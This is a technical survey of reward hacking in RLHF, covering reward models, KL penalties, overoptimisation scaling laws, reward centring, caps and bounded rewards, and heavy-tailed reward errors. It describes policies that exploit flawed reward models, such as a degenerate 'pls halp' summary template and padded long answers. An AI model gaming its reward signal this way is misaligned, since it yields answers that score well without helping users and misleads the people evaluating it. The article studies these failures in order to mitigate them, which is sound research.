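# Reward shaping, bounded rewards and information bottlenecks against reward hacking in RLHF

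## How a learned reward is optimised and exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Reward hacking, also called reward overoptimisation, occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. This happens because the score only approximates human preference, so training also favours answers whose scores are too high. Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy, mainly in 2024 and 2025, which either transform the score before the language model trains on it or restrict the information that the scoring network can use.

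### From comparisons to a policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied RLHF to summarising Reddit posts, and later work follows the same basic procedure. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on human-written summaries to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then sampled summaries from several sources and asked paid labellers to choose the better summary in each pair. Their public dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons.

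The scoring network, or reward model, starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and a response y this number is the proxy reward r(x, y). To fit it, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

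P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset, which pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected response's.

In the last step the language model itself changes. From here on it goes by the name of policy, written π, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model, written π₀. The aim is to maximise the average of

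r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term averages out to β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the SFT model's. This KL penalty has two purposes, according to Stiennon and colleagues. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned.

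Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for this step. The policy writes a response token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), every token receives its own KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response. A second network, the critic, predicts the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. PPO uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much more or less reward the token led to than expected. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that an update gains little from changing that probability a lot. The critic learns by minimising the squared error between its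 predictions and the actual returns.

The method works well enough that its failures matter. In the Reddit experiments, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a supervised model ten times larger.

### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

PPO approaches its goal by small steps, but the goal itself has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from it to derive a training method that needs no reinforcement learning. The best policy for a given β is

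πᵦ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the objective for one prompt rearranges into β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from πᵦ. The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is smallest, namely zero, when π equals πᵦ.

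This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies the SFT model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then normalises. A response that the SFT model would never produce stays at zero probability however high its score. For any two responses, tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the exponential of their score difference divided by β. With β = 1, a lead of 2.3 points multiplies the ratio by about ten, whether the scores are −2 and 0.3 or 8 and 10.3, so the effect of a given lead does not shrink at high scores. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.23 points has the same effect.

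The formula describes an ideal policy that a PPO run of ordinary length may not reach, and no one can compute Z(x) exactly because that requires summing over all possible responses. The formula is still the easiest way to see how changing the reward affects the policy.

### What the comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. A reward model that scores two responses 2 and 1 fits the data as well as one that scores them 102 and 101. More generally, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) imply the same preferences for any function C of the prompt alone. Equal scores on different prompts, such as a tax law question and a request for a poem, therefore need not mean equal quality.

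The offset does not change the optimal policy as long as the policy trains on the raw score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. In the tilting formula, the factor exp(C(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and every term of Z(x), so it cancels. Some researchers fix the offset anyway, to make the scores easier to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but this single shift for the whole dataset leaves the differences between prompts in place.

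Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that C(x) no longer cancels after any nonlinear transformation of the score, such as a cap. Methods that use such a transformation therefore first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

### The overoptimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues observed reward hacking in human evaluations. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model with KL penalties of varying strength, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

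The heavily optimised policy learned a template that the reward model scored highly and used it for posts on subjects as different as scars, debts and roommates. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". For a tenant with a broken refrigerator, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Many of the summaries ended with "pls halp", but they still gave the rough gist of each post.

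Human labels are too expensive for a systematic study of this effect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score is the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the gold reward as they did so. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy.

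In both cases the proxy reward climbed, while the gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b governs the decline. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, though Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxy reward models hardly did better than chance.

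They also found that policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold reward at the same distance from the initial policy. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much like early stopping, but did not raise its peak. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, the choice of β sets the stopping point on the curve, and raising the peak requires changing the reward or the reward model.

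These results date from the GPT-3 generation of models, and the fitted constants are now of historical interest, but the general picture has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and added the number of comparisons, M, which the older formulas left out. They prove for a simplified model, and find in their experiments, that the achievable gain over the starting policy grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the allowed KL divergence. The gain grows very slowly with M, since √log M rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested. For the smallest proxy a plain log M fits almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They selected responses from fixed pools by best-of-N, or reweighted the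 pools by the tilting formula, and did not train any policies.

### Three causes

The papers that propose remedies give three different explanations for why the gold reward falls. Each places the fault in a different part of the system, and fixing one fault can leave another in place.

Fu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the size of the scores. The critic is trained to predict returns under a squared-error loss. They hypothesise that very large rewards make the returns vary widely, so the critic's predictions get worse, the advantages become erratic, and the policy takes steps that are too big. Bounding the reward addresses this directly. In their PPO runs on Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, the critic's loss was much steadier with a bounded reward than with the raw one. This would be a fault in the optimiser, so it could damage a policy even if every score were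 accurate. It cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, which has no critic and no gradient steps.

Another explanation is that the highest scores may be too unreliable to be worth optimising. Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses, A and B, which people would prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time respectively. On the Bradley-Terry scale B scores 2.3 points higher than A, so with β = 1 the optimal policy makes B ten times more likely relative to A than it was before. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between A and B, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that their policy's win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to the SFT model's)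 tended to drop once the proxy reward passed a certain level in training. The corresponding remedy is to transform the reward so that it flattens at high scores, and raising the score further adds almost nothing to the reward the policy receives.

Gao and colleagues analyse a case where the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward normally distributed and the noise either normal or tightly bounded. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. The gold reward still rises, but only by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) times as much as the proxy reward. For the gold reward to fall, the relation between the two rewards has to weaken or reverse outside the range on which the reward model was trained. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason the gold reward eventually falls in their experiments.

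The third explanation is that the reward model relies on features that correlate with the labels in the training data but have nothing to do with what people want. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, call this reward misgeneralisation. Length is the standard example. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues scored the better version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues report optimised policies that gave very long answers where a short one would have been better. Miao and colleagues give two other examples, copied style without content and excessive caution. Their remedy is to train the reward model with an information bottleneck, an objective that penalises any information its internal representation retains about a response beyond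 what helps predict the preference.

The second and third causes overlap. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model that relies on length will be right at ordinary lengths and badly wrong at extreme ones, and its errors will collect among the highest scores. Flattening the top of the scale limits the damage but leaves the source in place, because an increasing transformation never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. A padded answer that outscored a concise one will not score below it afterwards. The bottleneck may correct the order, but it doesn't cap the scores, so it doesn't directly protect the critic. Centring, which subtracts a reference score, repairs none of the three faults by itself, but it removes the offset C(x), so that a cap or a curve acts at a comparable level of quality on every prompt.

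### Two meanings of reward shaping

Fu and colleagues use "reward shaping" to mean techniques that change the reward model's output without changing the model itself. The term is much older, and in the rest of reinforcement learning it refers to methods with a guarantee that the RLHF methods lack.

In its classical sense, shaping means giving an agent extra rewards along the way to speed up learning. Carelessly chosen extras can mislead it. In one well-known case an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to extra rewards of the wrong form and identified the right one. Assign each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, and for every move from s to s′ add

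γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a compact proof that this is safe. Over a whole trajectory the potentials of all intermediate states cancel, and what remains is the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The agent's policy does not affect the first state, and the other term vanishes over an infinite horizon if γ is below one and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplication by a positive constant, any other transformation may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

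In RLHF the prompt corresponds to the first state, so adding the offset C(x) is a change of this kind and leaves the optimal policy the same. The shaping methods for RLHF generally change the optimal policy. If f is the transformation, the new optimal policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(f(r(x, y))/β), which differs from the original unless f only adds a constant for each prompt. Even multiplying the reward by a positive number, which the classical theorem allows, changes the optimal policy, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Capping scores at 5 gives every response above 5 the same multiplier, so the optimal policy keeps the SFT model's relative probabilities among those responses. The designers of these methods intend the change, because with a weak KL penalty the policy that is optimal for the raw proxy reward may well be one that hacks it.

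## Centring rewards on reference outputs

Centring subtracts a reference reward from the proxy reward, so that zero means "as good as the reference". The centred reward is

z(x, y) = r(x, y) − r_ref(x)

The subtraction can remove the offset C(x) without changing the optimal policy if the reference reward depends only on the prompt. It can also make training less noisy. How well it does either depends on the choice of reference.

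### Choosing the reference

The simplest reference is one number for the whole dataset. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, shifts and rescales the reward model so that its scores for the initial model's responses have mean zero and variance one. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a variant that recomputes the mean and standard deviation for each training batch. Both methods leave the offset C(x) in place, as does the similar shift by Stiennon and colleagues.

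Subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt removes C(x), because the reward model adds the same offset to both responses. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample k responses to every training prompt from the SFT model before reinforcement learning begins. They score these responses once, store the average for each prompt, and subtract it from the reward during training. The result, which they call the contrastive reward, measures how much higher a response scores than the SFT model's average for that prompt.

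An average SFT response is easy to beat, so Wang and colleagues want the reference to be a good response that the policy can still reach. For helpfulness, they use a high quantile of the SFT model's scores, by default the 85th percentile. To estimate it, they sample 64 responses per prompt and train two small predictors, one for a prompt's mean score and one for the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the mean plus 0.7 standard deviations gives roughly the 75th percentile, and other multiples give other quantiles. For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough. A refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness because almost any attempt at an answer would beat it.

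The reference can also come from the policy itself. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, replace PPO with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 that treats the whole response as one action and needs no critic. In the leave-one-out version, RLOO, the policy writes k responses to the same prompt, and each response's reference is the average score of the others:

zᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

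Here r already includes the KL penalty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping but also drops the critic. It samples a group of G responses, 64 in the original experiments, and subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each response's reward. Because that average includes the response itself, rᵢ minus the average differs from the leave-one-out value only by a factor of 1 − 1/G, which is 0.98 for 64 responses.

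GRPO then divides the centred rewards by the group's standard deviation. When all responses to a prompt score nearly alike, the division scales up their small differences to the same size as large differences on other prompts. Because GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, the division works much like giving each prompt its own KL coefficient β.

SFT samples, quantiles and canned refusals stay fixed during training, so the policy can come to outscore them. A reference drawn from the current policy rises as the policy improves, so the leave-one-out reward averages zero however good the policy has become. The difference matters when the centred reward is then put through a flattening curve such as the sigmoid σ. Suppose training has raised all responses to a prompt by three points since the SFT model. Their scores are now near z = 3 relative to an average SFT response, where σ has a slope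 of 0.045, but near zero relative to each other, where the slope is 0.25. The curve has therefore slowed further progress to less than a fifth of its initial rate with the fixed reference, and not at all with the moving one. Shen and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which a second round of training takes its reference responses from the policy that the first round produced.

### Why the optimum does not move

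Subtracting any function b(x) of the prompt alone from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, because the factor exp(−b(x)/β) cancels in the tilting formula, just as the factor from adding the offset C(x) does.

A second argument gives a stronger result. For any policy, the average of r(x, y) − b(x) equals the average of r(x, y) minus the average of b(x) over prompts. The policy does not influence which prompts it receives, so subtracting b(x) changes the objective by the same amount for every policy. The best policy therefore stays the best, both among all policies and among those that a network of a given size can represent. This holds even if the reference is a random string of words, as long as its score is subtracted from the reward of every response to the prompt.

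References from the current policy need a different argument, because they do depend on the policy. If one literally maximised the expected difference between two responses from the same policy, every policy would score zero. RLOO avoids this by treating the other responses' scores as constants when it computes the gradient. REINFORCE estimates the gradient by multiplying ∇log π(y|x) by the reward, and subtracting b changes the average of that product by b times

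Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Given the prompt, the other responses are independent of yᵢ, so their average reward can serve as the baseline b without biasing the gradient. The mathematical survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists RLOO as an unbiased estimator with reduced variance.

Centring on SFT samples is therefore redundant in these algorithms, because any constant subtracted from the rewards of all responses to a prompt cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group average. Fu and colleagues prove this for GRPO, where multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant also makes no difference. In their runs, the training curves for raw and linearly normalised rewards nearly coincided.

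### Less noise in the gradient

Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient, but it can greatly change how much individual samples vary around that average. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two responses that score 6 and 5, and its one parameter is the log-odds of the better response. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse. Multiplied by the raw scores, a sample gives either 3 or −2.5. The average is 0.25, which correctly favours the better response, but each sample differs from it by 2.75, eleven times its size. It would take 121 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.25. After subtracting 5.5 from the scores, both samples give exactly 0.25.

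Leave-one-out centring achieves something similar without knowing the average score in advance. For two responses its gradient estimate works out as

½ · (r₁ − r₂) · (∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x))

and for larger groups it is the average of this expression over all pairs. Only score differences on the same prompt enter, and those are what the reward model learned from comparisons. The designers of GRPO make the same point in its favour. Statisticians call such an average over pairs a U-statistic. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's gradient is one too. They also prove that with large samples GRPO is equivalent to an idealised algorithm with access to the current policy's value function, its true expected reward. PPO's critic has to learn an approximation of that function.

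Ahmadian and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of baseline matters. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's reference summaries. REINFORCE with a moving average of all past rewards as its baseline, in effect one constant for all prompts, won 70.7% of the time. RLOO won 74.2% with two responses per prompt and 77.9% with four. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-7B, the three win rates were 55.3%, 62.2% and 64.1%. RLOO also had more responses to learn from at each step, so the better baseline may not account for all of the gain.

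PPO did worse in the same experiments, with 67.6% on summaries and 32.0% on dialogue. The dialogue result may be weak evidence about PPO in general, since its policy's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues reported each method's checkpoint with the highest test reward and did not study overoptimisation, so their results don't show whether leave-one-out centring delays reward hacking.

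### Does centring alone improve a policy?

Wang and colleagues tested centring on its own, without any curve. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the helpfulness task with PPO, using either the raw or the centred reward, over a range of KL penalties. Centring made no difference to performance. They point out that this is expected in theory, since centring doesn't change the optimisation target, and their 20,000-step runs were long enough for training to converge.

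Shen and colleagues report the opposite. They trained Llama 7B on dialogue, summarisation and safety datasets, using PPO with and without contrastive rewards. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and three human annotators decided the cases where it declared a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. On harmlessness prompts, the contrastive policy won 32.4% of comparisons, lost 14.7% and tied the rest. On summaries, it won 59% and lost 31%. The abstract's claim of a substantial improvement rests partly on these figures, each based on about 100 prompts.

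The paper's other measurements are less clear. UltraRM-13B, a public reward model that the policies never trained against, preferred the contrastive policy's summaries to PPO's 74% of the time, but its responses on the dialogue and safety data only 54.4% and 51.8% of the time. With 500 prompts the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the safety result is indistinguishable from a tie. PairRM, another public model, preferred the contrastive policy to PPO between 75% and 78% of the time on all three datasets. On every dataset it also preferred the contrastive policy more often over PPO than over the SFT model, which suggests that by its standard PPO had not improved on its starting point. After training from Mistral-7B, the contrastive and PPO policies scored 6.90 and 6.88 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The gap was larger on RED-EVAL, a set of adversarial prompts, where attacks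 succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive policy and 11.6% against PPO. Some results are also inconsistent between tables. For helpfulness, the main comparison with PPO gives 58% wins and 35% losses, while the ablation gives 48% and 29.5% with five reference samples.

Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why their method should help. It assumes that rewards are either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that the reward model accepts a bad response, c₁ the chance that it rejects a good one, and p the chance that a response is truly good. The expected contrastive reward is then supposed to equal

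(1 − c₀ − c₁) · Pr(r ≠ r_ref) · (2p − 1)

so that prompts on which the reward model is unreliable count for less. The formula fails in a simple case. At the start of training the policy is the SFT model, so the expected difference between its reward and the reference reward must be zero. With a perfect reward model and p = 0.8, the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6, or about 0.19. The proof takes the chance that the two rewards differ to be the same for good and bad responses, which does not follow from the theorem's stated assumption of conditional independence.

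The conflict with Wang and colleagues' null result has more plausible explanations. The cancellation proof applies to the optimum, but PPO takes a limited number of noisy steps, guided by an imperfect critic, so two runs with the same optimum can have different policies during training. Shen and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, and they do not report training to convergence. Their ablation on the number of reference samples fits this account. The stored average is a function of the prompt whether it comes from one sample or five, so the optimum is the same in both cases. Yet on summaries the margin over PPO was 3 points with one sample and 28 with five. The difference has to come from the course of training, or from chance in a small evaluation.

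Even so, variance reduction should help PPO less than REINFORCE, because PPO already subtracts the critic's prediction of the return. It is also hard to predict whether centring will help or hurt PPO, because Shen and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model, so its first predictions may be closer to the raw scores than to the centred ones.

Their method also does more than centre. PPO implementations often divide rewards by a running standard deviation. Shen and colleagues found that this slowed learning, because the standard deviation kept growing, and they removed it. It is unclear whether their PPO baseline kept this step; if it did, some of the gain may come from the removal. They then multiplied the centred reward by

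λ = (running mean of r) / (running mean of z)

to restore its original scale. If raw rewards average 4 and centred ones average 1, λ is 4. Since the KL penalty stays on its own scale, this has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by four. The numerator also contains the reward model's arbitrary offset, so adding a constant to every score would change how hard the policy optimises. Early in training, when the policy still resembles the SFT model and z averages close to zero, the formula can produce very large factors. The cancellation proof covers the subtraction but not this multiplication, and the comparison with PPO does not separate the two.

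Shen and colleagues also found that contrastive rewards helped most on prompts where the SFT model's responses had scored low, which they interpret as the difficult prompts. But scores on different prompts are not comparable, so some of these prompts may simply have had a low offset C(x).

Subtracting the same constant from the reward on every prompt does not prevent reward hacking either, even with rescaling. Fu and colleagues normalised the reward by its running mean and standard deviation in one-epoch PPO runs on Gemma2-2B. The final policy collapsed, as did the one trained on the raw reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, they beat the SFT model on 0.12% and 0.37% of prompts respectively.

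### Centring before a curve

Once a nonlinear transformation follows, the reference does affect the optimum. Take one prompt with two responses that score 5 and 6, and another with responses that score −3 and −2. The lead is one point in each case, so the reward model predicts that people would choose the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. Applying a sigmoid to the raw scores destroys this equality:

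| Scores | Gap after σ(r) | Gap after centring on the lower response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.004 | 0.231 |
| −3 and −2 | 0.072 | 0.231 |

Without centring, the incentive to prefer the better response is 17 times stronger on the second prompt, only because of where the scores lie. With β = 0.1 and uncentred rewards, the optimal policy raises the odds of the better response by about 4% on the first prompt and doubles them on the second. With centred rewards, it multiplies the odds by ten on both prompts.

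The level of the reference also matters. If the reference response on the first prompt had scored 8 instead of 5, the two centred scores would be −3 and −2, and the gap would shrink to 0.072. An unlucky reference sample would do little harm with a linear reward, but it changes what the policy learns when a curve is applied after centring. Deliberately setting the reference at a high quantile also changes what the policy learns, because it moves the flat part of the curve further up the quality scale.

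Experiments support centring. When Wang and colleagues applied their log-sigmoid curve to raw scores, in effect using zero as the reference for every prompt, the policy did worse than with no transformation. Fu and colleagues compared centred and uncentred versions of sigmoid-like curves on Gemma2-2B and found higher win rates with centring. They attribute this to the start of training, when centred scores lie near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, while raw scores can lie anywhere on the curve. Using even one SFT response per prompt as the reference clearly beat using none.

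## Putting an upper limit on the reward

Centring gives every prompt the same zero point, but a response can still score far above it. A cap limits how much of a high score reaches the policy. How well the cap protects against reward hacking depends mainly on the KL penalty and on where the cap is set relative to the scores of good responses.

### Fixed and moving limits

The simplest cap is a hard ceiling, min(r, c), which replaces every score above c with c. The policy then gains nothing by raising a response's score above c.

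A suitable c depends on the reward model, because reward models score on different scales. Some methods avoid the choice by taking the limits from the scores seen so far in training. Clipping keeps the reward within one standard deviation of the mean:

clip(r, μ − s, μ + s)

Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation, and a score outside the interval moves to its nearer end. Running min-max scaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1:

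(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

Both caps are weak because their limits rise with the policy's scores. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so clipping sets the upper limit at 1. A response that scores 1 still gets a higher reward than an average one, so the policy learns to produce such responses. This raises the mean and, with it, the limit. If the mean reaches 6, a response that scores 7 is no longer clipped. A mean over the whole training history lags behind the policy, which slows the rise but doesn't stop it.

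Min-max scaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1, but it doesn't compress high scores more than low ones. As long as the two extremes stay the same, it is a linear function, and dividing the reward by the range r_max − r_min has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient β by that range. Suppose scores have ranged from 0 to 2, and then a faulty response scores 12. That response gets a reward of 1, and the reward for a good response that scores 2 drops from 1 to 0.17. The faulty response is still six times as far above the minimum as the good one. The KL penalty is in effect six times stronger than before, which restrains good and bad changes alike. This may be why min-max scaling held up for one epoch in Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, while clipping did not.

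Smooth limits flatten the reward gradually, so a higher score always earns slightly more and some incentive remains at every level. As the centred reward z grows, the sigmoid σ(z) rises from 0 towards 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, rises from −1 towards 1. The log-sigmoid used by Wang and colleagues is bounded only from above.

### How the protection depends on β

If the shaped reward f lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply no response's probability by more than exp(1/β). By the tilting formula, the factor for a response is

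πᵦ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = exp(f(y)/β) / Z(x)

The numerator is at most exp(1/β), and the denominator, the SFT model's average of exp(f/β), is at least 1 because f is never negative. The ratio is therefore at most exp(1/β). For a reward that ranges over an interval of width B, the same argument gives a limit of exp(B/β). The KL divergence is the policy's average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it cannot exceed B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove a bound of this order and use B to control how far a policy can move.

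The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls. With B = 1, the largest possible factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Fu and colleagues trained with β = 0.005, which makes the factor about 10⁸⁷, too large to restrict the optimum in practice. Any benefit they saw from bounded rewards must therefore have come from how training proceeded, for example from a steadier critic or from weak gradients near the limit.

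For an example, take a prompt to which the SFT model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.90, a good answer with probability 0.0999, and an exploit, meaning a bad answer that the reward model overrates, with probability 0.0001. Their scores are 0, 2 and 12. The tilting formula gives these optimal policies:

| Reward | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 5.0% | 4.1% | 90.9% |
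| Ceiling of 3 | 1 | 54.9% | 45.0% | 0.1% |
| Ceiling of 3 | 0.1 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| Ceiling of 2 | 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With the raw score and β = 1, the exploit's 12-point lead over an ordinary answer multiplies its odds relative to that answer by e¹², about 163,000, which more than makes up for its rarity. A ceiling of 3 reduces that factor to about 20. At β = 0.1, however, its remaining one-point lead over the good answer multiplies its odds relative to that answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which again outweighs its rarity.

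More generally, an exploit with SFT probability p gets at most half of the optimal policy's probability as long as β is at least B / log(1/p). For p = 0.0001 and B = 1, this threshold is about 0.11. Rarer exploits are easier to limit because a smaller β is enough, but nobody knows p for an exploit that hasn't been found yet.

The last row of the table shows another form of protection, which does not depend on β. Under a ceiling of 2, the exploit and the good answer earn the same reward, so they keep the ratio of one to 999 that they had in the SFT model. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy under a hard ceiling becomes the SFT model restricted to responses that score at least c. If most of those are good, most of the policy's output will be good. The ceiling of 3 fails at low β because only the exploit reaches it.

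A smooth limit comes close to this but leaves a small gap. With σ(z), the good answer gets a reward of 0.881 and the exploit gets almost 1. The optimal policy chooses the exploit 0.3% of the time at β = 0.1, but 99% of the time at β = 0.01.

Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the scores as the user's true utility and look for the shaped reward, bounded between 0 and B, whose optimal policy has the highest average utility. The best one is a step function that gives B to every response with utility above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold for each prompt equals the average utility of the resulting policy, and a simple search can find it from samples of the base model. In their example, a language model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on the true utilities raises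 the neutral answer's probability only to 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

They tested a relaxed version of the step in methods that steer a model while it generates text, without training it. GPT-4 judged the outputs at least as good as each baseline's in more than 66% of comparisons, averaged over the settings. They also report that bounding the reward reduced reward hacking in these methods.

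Their theorem doesn't cover errors in the scores, though. Applied to the example in the table with B = 3 and β = 1, the step gives 69% to the good answer and 0.07% to the exploit, a better result than a ceiling of 3 gives. At β = 0.1 the exact threshold rises to just under 12, so only the exploit earns the reward and the policy almost always produces it. In practice, the samples used to find the threshold would rarely include the exploit. Without it, the threshold would be just below 2, and the good answer would also earn the reward.

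### Heavy-tailed errors

A bounded reward also prevents a failure that the KL penalty cannot. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward U into the true quality V and an error X, so that U = V + X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential:

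e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Power laws have this property, whereas normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the SFT model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to a/t, for some constant a. Responses above the threshold then contribute at least a to the average reward. As t grows, these responses become rarer and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

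Let the probability of scoring above t be t⁻³, and let a = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy puts 1% of its probability on scores above 1,000, and its KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is 0.0003, and the gain is still at least about 10 points. If the tail were exponential, e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 however large t was.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the SFT model also has almost the same average quality. Such a policy can therefore earn an enormous reward while being almost no better than the SFT model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. For language models, the result requires only that each step appends a token and that the reward depends on the finished text. The error need not be independent of quality. However, the result shows only that such policies exist,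 and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

In theory, if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as β approaches zero.

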